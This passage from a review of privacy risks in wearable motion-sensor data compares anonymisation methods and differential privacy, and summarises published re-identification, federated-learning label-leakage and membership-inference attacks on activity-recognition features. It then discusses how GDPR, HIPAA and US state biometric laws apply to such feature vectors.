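The table puts the five methods side by side, with scores before and after protection:

| Source | People | What the method hides | Attacker retrained on protected data? | Attacker's score | Activity recognition |
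|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekzadeh and colleagues | 24 | Identity | No | 96.2% to 7.0% | 92.5% to 92.9% |
| Fujimoto and colleagues | 24 | Identity | Unclear | 53.2% to 7.3% | 90.3% to 87.4% |
| Fujimoto and colleagues, LightGBM | 9 | Identity | Probably | 71.7% to 32.3% | 91.4% to 89.4% |
| *CLOAK* | 24 | Gender | Yes | About 93% to 54–57% | 97.5% to 97.2% |
| *CFD-HAR* | 24 | Height, weight, age and gender | None reported | Identity: 79% to 11% | 94% to 77% |
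| Hasegawa and Fujino | 24, 10 and 30 | Identity | Yes, in a separate test | Near chance if fixed; higher than for original signals if retrained | 0.5% to 11% lower |

The scores are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in activities, classifiers and measures. All five papers use MotionSense, so much of the evidence comes from the same 24 people carrying a phone in a trouser pocket.

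### Differential privacy

These tests can only show how well particular attackers do. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds for every attacker, including future ones. In the usual definition, which Bai, He and colleagues (2026) give in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, two datasets that differ in one person's record must produce any given output with similar probability. If a watch protects its own windows, the equivalent rule for any two windows *x* and *x*′ and any output *o* is

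Pr[*M*(*x*) = *o*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x*′) = *o*]

where *M* is the randomised alteration and a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. Seeing the output can change an attacker's odds between two wearers by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*. If *n* wearers are equally likely, no classifier can identify the right one with more than *e*^*ε*/(*e*^*ε* + *n* − 1) accuracy. Retraining does not help, because further processing of the output cannot weaken the guarantee.

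But the guarantee covers everything about the window, including the activity. These are the highest possible accuracies from one altered window, if all wearers and activities are equally common:

| *ε* for the whole window | Identifying one of 24 wearers | Recognising one of 6 activities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 18.1% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 46.6% | 80.1% |

The *CLOAK* paper makes a similar objection: the noise suppresses useful and private information alike.

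Repeated releases weaken the guarantee further, because the values of *ε* add up. Even with *ε* = 0.01 per window, an hour of 2.56-second windows gives a total of about 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of more than a million. Malekzadeh and colleagues rejected this form of differential privacy because movement repeats from window to window, which means only heavy noise would protect it.

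Fujimoto and colleagues tested a common version on MotionSense, adding random noise from a Laplace distribution to the sensor data. The noise grows as *ε* shrinks:

| *ε* | Activity F1 | Identity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| 3.0 | 85.1% | 49.3% |
| 1.0 | 75.5% | 33.6% |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| 0.1 | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Identification fell to chance only when the noise had also made activity recognition nearly useless.

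If *ε* = 1 covered a whole window, accuracy could not exceed 10.6%, but the identity score at that setting was 33.6%. Laplace noise of this size protects at best a single number that varies by no more than one unit, and each window contained 256 numbers. The guarantee for the window is therefore no better than 256*ε*, or 25.6 at the strongest setting, which would allow the odds to change by a factor of about 130 billion. A guarantee that weak is not useful, so the low identity score at the strongest setting shows only that one attacker failed.

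Differential privacy is better suited to statistics about groups, where the noise can be small compared with the total. Bai and colleagues used wrist recordings of 151 people, with each moment labelled as one of 11 activities, to publish the three most common activities in each age group. Ordinary differential privacy can give too little protection here because someone who is asleep now was probably asleep a minute ago, so an attacker can infer a hidden entry from those around it. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly each activity predicts the next and adjusted the randomness to account for this. Their method ranked the activities at least as accurately as an earlier method at every privacy level they tested. Because it publishes only the rankings, it could not replace the signal that a fitness app needs to follow one person's exercise.

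## What leaves the device and what this means for the wearer

If a watch runs the whole network itself and shows the result only on its own screen, an outsider would have to break into the watch to get the features. Otherwise, the risk depends on what the system releases:

| What the system releases | Who can receive it | What attackers have inferred from it in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Activity labels or a simpler motion signal | An app or server | Detailed activities, daily routines |
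| Feature vectors | A server, or outside developers who use its features | Identity, age, sex, signs of illness |
| Updates to a shared model | The server that coordinates training | What the wearer was doing, which recordings are the wearer's |
| The trained model | Anyone who can use it | Whose recordings may have trained it |

### Activity labels and simpler signals

*Sensor Privacy as a Spectrum* (Paul, Bovero and colleagues, 2026) tested a signal even sparser than a list of activities. A simple detector on the sensor chip released a single bit for each second or so of movement, 1 for "shake" and 0 for "no shake". Eleven people wore five sensors while walking, jogging, climbing and descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. The attacker saw only the bits and tried to infer which of the seven activities the wearer was doing.

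With the windows in random order, the attacker was correct about 30–35% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. One bit has only two values, so the attacker can give at most two different answers. If the activities are equally common, this limits accuracy to 2/7, or 29%. An uneven mix of activities or access to several bits per window would raise the limit slightly.

With the bits in their original order, accuracy rose to between 56% and 67%. A single bit has only two possible values, but ten bits in a row can form 1,024 patterns. A long run of zeros suggests sitting, standing or lying, while regular switching between 0 and 1 suggests a rhythm. The attacker did best without knowing where the sensor was or anything about the person's build. Extra information cannot hurt an ideal attacker, so the differences between these scores probably reflect the classifiers more than the signal.

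The attacker did not need training data from the same kind of device. After training on the trouser-pocket phone recordings in MotionSense, it recognised activities from the new sensors' bits with 59–63% accuracy, depending on the sensor's position on the body.

A single bit reveals much less about detailed wrist movements. In another dataset, with 21 gestures recorded at the wrist, the attacker was right 26% of the time with the bits and 86% with the full accelerometer and gyroscope signals. A company that only needs to know whether someone is moving could protect its customers considerably by sending one bit. Paul and colleagues also suggest combining outputs over short periods of varying length, which would disrupt the order that helped the attacker.

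The attacker in these tests was inferring activities, not identities. But a long record of activities reveals a routine, and the NHANES study of 20-minute activity totals found that routines can identify people.

### Feature vectors

A company that receives feature vectors may also share them. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* describes "feature APIs", services that return feature vectors to outside developers for searching, grouping or personalisation. A thief who copies the database also gets the vectors, but needs named recordings to identify anyone. The thief can get those recordings by copying the customer accounts too.

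Vectors from different encoders are not directly comparable, which gives some protection when companies train their own encoders. This protection disappears if they use the same published encoder. Even if their encoders differ, an attacker may be able to convert one encoder's vectors into another's, as researchers have done for faces and brain signals.

Paul and colleagues also tested how little labelled data an attacker needs to infer activities with a pretrained encoder. Accuracy exceeded 67% with labels for 0.5% of a dataset and 77% with labels for 2%. They also looked for signs that feature vectors could link people across two public datasets. The vectors clustered by dataset rather than by person, and the matches between datasets were few and weak.

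This result may not show how often an attacker could link recordings when devices and positions differ. Different teams recorded the two datasets, apparently with different participants, and if nobody took part in both, there was no correct match to find. Paul and colleagues consider the risk higher when the devices and their positions match, as they would for two recordings from the same model of watch.

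### Updates from federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their recordings to a server. The server sends the current model to each watch. The watch trains it on its wearer's recordings and sends back the new weights, or the gradients for updating them. The server averages these updates into a new model and starts another round.

The updates can still reveal what the wearer was doing. Bock, Hopp and colleagues (2025), in *Label Leakage in Federated Inertial-based Human Activity Recognition*, studied attacks on the gradients of the network's last layer. This layer has one adjustable constant for each activity, called a bias, which raises or lowers that activity's score. With the usual activity loss, averaged over a batch of windows, the gradient for the bias of activity *k* is

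*g*ₖ = (average probability the model gives to *k*) − (share of windows labelled *k*)

Suppose an untrained model gives each of four activities a probability of 0.25. A watch trains it on 100 windows and sends the server these gradients:

| Activity | Windows on the watch | Gradient | 0.25 minus the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 60 | −0.35 | 0.60 |
| Sitting | 30 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Running | 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
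| Lying | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The server can compute the last column, which shows how the wearer spent the time. With a trained model, the average probabilities are no longer all 0.25, so the server has to estimate them and makes more errors.

Bock and colleagues tested five attacks on recordings of 18 people doing sports and 22 people extracting DNA from onions and tomatoes. When batches contained 100 windows in random order, the best attack on untrained models recovered about 97% of the activity labels in the sports data and 81% in the laboratory data, averaged over activities. With trained models, two of the attacks recovered about 70% and 40–47%.

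Keeping the windows in time order made the leak worse, because a batch then often contained only one activity. Two attacks recovered more than 90% of the sports labels even from trained models. Clipping the gradients and adding noise to them gave only limited protection.

These attacks do not identify the wearer, but the server may already know which account sent the update. If so, it would have a partial record of a named customer's activities. The method also requires labelled windows of sensor data on the watch, and everyday users rarely provide labels.

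*Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a different attack, in which the server tries to pick out one participant's recordings from a mixture. The server keeps the model uploaded by the target's watch and runs it on windows the server already has from the target and other people. The model tends to be more confident about its own wearer. For example, it might give "walking" a probability of 0.98 for the wearer's windows and 0.70 for someone else's. A second classifier learns this difference and uses it to judge whether windows from unknown people came from the target.

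On five public datasets, the attack correctly classified 66% to 92% of windows after several rounds of training. Half the test windows came from the target, so guessing would score 50%. Two standard techniques against overfitting made little consistent difference.

The test was easy in one respect, because the other half of the windows came from only one or two people. The percentages for one dataset also appear to come from test sets of only 79 to 90 windows, so one window changes the score by more than a percentage point. The server also needs labelled recordings of the target before the attack begins. Someone with such recordings could train an ordinary identity classifier on them, and Chen and colleagues do not measure how much the uploaded model adds.

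Cryptography can let the server compute the average without seeing any single update, but the averaged model could still leak private information. *Preliminary Results on Sensitive Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition* (Presotto, Civitarese and Bettini, 2022) reports an early attempt to infer from this model which people had helped to train it, using phone recordings from a dataset of 60 people. The attack worked for walking but not for sitting, which people do in much the same way.

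Presotto and colleagues call their attacker unrealistic because it trained on some of the participants' data. In the main test, the same people also appeared in both the attack's training and test sets, labelled by whether they had taken part. The attack could therefore have succeeded by recognising the people, even if the model contained no trace of their participation.

### The trained model

Membership inference means working out whether someone's data was used to train a model. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* tests this for heart signals. In its strongest attack, the attacker averages the feature vectors of a person's windows and measures the distance from that average to the five nearest people known to have been in the training data. A short distance suggests that the person was too.

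This attack perfectly separated participants from other people in two small groups of patients when the encoders were trained by contrastive learning, but its AUROC was only about 0.69 on the largest dataset. When the encoders were trained to fill in hidden parts of the signal, the AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.75 across the five datasets.

The people outside the training data came from other datasets, so the attack's perfect scores may reflect differences in hospital equipment or signal processing. The paper acknowledges this but argues that revealing which institution a recording came from is itself a privacy risk. The attack's target false-alarm rate of 1% also can't be measured reliably with only a handful of people.

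Participation can be sensitive even if the recordings are not. One of the two small groups consists of patients with congestive heart failure, so learning that someone was in it reveals their diagnosis. A motion encoder trained only on patients with Parkinson's disease could create the same problem.

### How realistic is an attack?

All of these results come from researchers using research datasets. None of the papers documents a company, insurer or employer identifying a real person from features computed for activity recognition. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that this does not happen, because someone who made such a match would have little reason to announce it and the wearer might never notice.

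The risk from outsiders is arguably low. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* considers re-identification by third parties unlikely, since often only the team that ran a study can link its records to names. An outsider would need the features, named recordings of the same people and a motive. Email addresses and location histories may also be easier ways to identify an app's customers.

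Suppose a study publishes the features of 10,000 people, and an attacker has named recordings of 200 of them. If the attacker's first choice is right 5% of the time, roughly as in the later-day NHANES test, the attack will correctly match ten people, but the attacker will not know which ten. At the 94% rate in *WristPrint*, which used a much shorter list of candidates and longer recordings, the attack would correctly match 188. The published features might be fairly safe from an attacker with one short recording per person but not from one with months of recordings.

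The case for treating features as identifying is strongest for the company that sells the watch, because it already has both the features and recordings linked to names, which an outsider lacks. Stored feature vectors can also be analyzed later with better classifiers. After a leak, wearers can't change physical traits such as leg length the way they could change a password.

A stranger who finds a single unlabelled feature vector will probably learn little about whose it is, but may still be able to infer the wearer's sex or approximate age.

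### What the wearer could lose

An insurer that matched a customer to a participant in an anonymous health study, as in the *WristPrint* scenario, would see that participant's entire health record. A wrong match can also do harm, because the insurer may attribute a stranger's illness to the customer. The customer might receive a higher quote without learning why, and so have no chance to correct the mistake.

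Features could also help companies follow someone from one account or service to another. If a person closes a fitness account and opens a new one under another name, a company that has kept the old feature vectors can compare them with the new ones. Two companies that use the same encoder could compare their customers in a similar way, without exchanging names. Even an uncertain match could affect the customer, since an advertiser may find a list of ten likely accounts useful.

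The data may also reveal a wearer's traits even if the wearer is not identified. Paul and colleagues cite research showing that accelerometer data can reveal location, body features and typed text. The 2026 models also estimate age, sex and illness, and an employer or insurer could use these estimates to judge someone who has never disclosed that information.

Such estimates are often wrong for individuals even when they look good on average. *Inertia-1* reports an AUROC of 0.81 for antidepressant use, its stand-in for depression. If the scores of people who do and don't take antidepressants follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that finds 71% of those who take them also flags 25% of those who don't. Among 1,000 wearers, of whom 100 take antidepressants, that threshold would correctly flag 71 people and wrongly flag 225, so an employer who acted on the list would be wrong about three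 quarters of the people on it.

### Why consent to activity tracking may not be enough

Someone who turns on step counting agrees to let a company count their steps. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* explains that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent to step counting therefore does not cover matching the wearer to a health study, which is a different purpose.

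Informed consent is difficult with learned features because the company may not know what the features reveal. When it asks for permission, it can truthfully say that it collects them to recognise activities. Two years later, a researcher might find that the same features predict a disease. If the company has kept them, it can make that prediction for every customer without collecting anything new.

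People also have the right to withdraw consent. A company can then delete their recordings and feature vectors, but the encoder's weights may still reflect their data. Chen and colleagues report that researchers have begun to use membership tests to check whether a person's data still influences a model after attempts to remove it. The weaknesses of the heart-signal tests suggest that such a check needs to carefully compare the person with similar people who were never in the training data.

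The GDPR allows companies to use personal data on grounds other than consent, such as a contract with the customer or the company's own legitimate interests. It also limits the reuse of data for incompatible purposes, but treats scientific research as compatible if the researchers apply suitable safeguards. A wearer's recordings may therefore be used in a study that the wearer did not specifically agree to.

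People's willingness to share also depends on who receives the data. The same review cites a 2024 survey in which most US adults were relatively comfortable sharing data with healthcare providers. This is weak evidence of how they would feel if an advertiser received the same data.

### When a feature vector is personal data in the EU

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A watch company that stores feature vectors under a customer's account therefore holds personal data, even if nobody could identify the customer from the numbers alone. It is harder to determine whether the vectors are still personal data after the company removes the customer's name and gives them to someone else.

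In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to a consulting firm. IAPP's *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* explains that, under the ruling, the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

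The Court held that the original collector's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the collector can identify them, not on whether the recipient can. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. A watch company would therefore probably have to tell its customers about a research partner that receives only coded vectors.

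The EDPB's draft guidelines build on this ruling. According to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026), they ask whether the data relate to a person and whether that person is identifiable with means that the holder is reasonably likely to use. For feature vectors, the answers might look like this:

| Who holds the vectors | What else they have | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Watch company | Customer accounts | Personal data |
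| Research partner | No names or other recordings, and no realistic way to get them | Possibly anonymous for this partner |
| Anyone on the internet | In some cases, named recordings of the same people | Difficult to treat as anonymous |

Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) explains that under the draft, the likelihood of successful identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. It can be insignificant because identification would take disproportionate time or money, for example. A legal ban on identification can also count towards meeting this standard, but a ban in a contract carries less weight, so the watch company could not rely only on its partner's promise not to look for names.

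Freshfields explains that the draft's questions about singling out, linkage and inference are three tests for anonymity. A dataset that groups thousands of windows under one customer code would probably fail the singling-out test, even if it contained no names. Removing the codes would help, but an attacker might still be able to group the windows by comparing their vectors.

The second test, as William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* describes it, is whether someone can link a record "with certainty or high likelihood" to the same person's record in another dataset. A first-choice accuracy of 5% would hardly meet that description, but 94% probably would. The third test is whether someone can draw a specific and meaningful inference. A reliable prediction of a wearer's sex or disease might count.

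After a failed test, the holder still has to examine whether the failure allows identification in practice. A low score from a single probe would not rule that out, because the holder also has to consider other methods that someone is reasonably likely to use.

The draft guidelines were open for public consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). They are the regulators' interpretation of the law, which courts may disagree with.

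### When movement features are biometric data

The GDPR's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, so it can cover how someone walks. The data must result from specific technical processing and must "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. A network's feature vector meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how well it distinguishes the wearer from other people, which is hard to judge from tests on a few people.

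The strictest rules apply when someone processes biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a person. They would probably cover a watch that unlocks by recognising its owner's walk, but probably not one that computes the same vector only to count steps, even if the vector could identify the owner. If the company later used stored vectors to find matching customers, its purpose would change and the strictest rules could apply.

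The GDPR gives health data similar protection. Vectors that a company uses to estimate a customer's risk of diabetes could count as health data, even if they were useless for identification.

### Proposed changes to the EU definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), the proposal would not necessarily have treated data as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. A company that received feature vectors but could not itself identify the wearers would have had a stronger argument that the GDPR did not apply to it.

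The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change in a joint opinion, which the Council of the EU dates to 11 February 2026. According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they wanted the law to define what personal data is rather than what it isn't. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal, since this would affect which data the law protects.

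The member states rejected the new definition in their negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). An earlier Council paper proposed moving the existing guidance on identifiability into the binding articles of the GDPR and asking the EDPB for an opinion on pseudonymisation.

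White reports that in late October 2026, the European Parliament still had to agree on its own position before the final negotiations could proceed. The existing definition continues to apply because the proposal changes the law only if Parliament and the Council adopt it.

### Health and biometric laws in the United States

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that handle data for them. It usually does not cover companies that sell watches directly to consumers. HIPAA may therefore protect a recording that a hospital makes for treatment, but not the same recording in a fitness app.

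An organisation covered by HIPAA can share health data more freely after removing identifying information. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* describes two ways to do this. Under Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, device serial numbers and most dates. Under Expert Determination, an expert certifies that the risk of identification is minimal.

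The Safe Harbor list includes fingerprints and voiceprints but does not mention gait. Its last category, any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, could cover some feature vectors. According to the review, institutions differ in what they treat as identifying. One hospital might therefore publish vectors that another would withhold.

HIPAA's Expert Determination method suits learned features better than Safe Harbor does, because the expert can test whether the features identify the wearer. Once an organisation has properly de-identified the features, HIPAA no longer regulates them, though a contract or another law may still restrict their use.

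State laws cover some of the companies that HIPAA leaves out, but their definitions differ:

| Law | How the definition applies to movement |
|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, as passed in 2008 | Lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry, but not gait |
| California Consumer Privacy Act, as passed in 2018 and amended by voters in 2020 | Includes gait patterns and exercise data that contain identifying information |
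| Washington My Health My Data Act, as passed in 2023 | Includes gait patterns that contain identifying information, and health information inferred from other data |

Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their biometric identifiers without written consent, but a feature vector of someone's walk does not appear to count as a biometric identifier. California's definition of biometric information includes gait data, but only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to establish someone's identity. A company that computes features only for activity recognition could argue that they fall outside this definition.

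Washington's law may cover more, because its definition of biometric data does not depend on the company's purpose. It also covers health information a company infers with machine learning. A company needs consent to collect consumer health data unless it needs the data to provide a product or service the person requested. Counting steps for a customer would probably meet that exception, while predicting the customer's risk of depression for an insurer would not.
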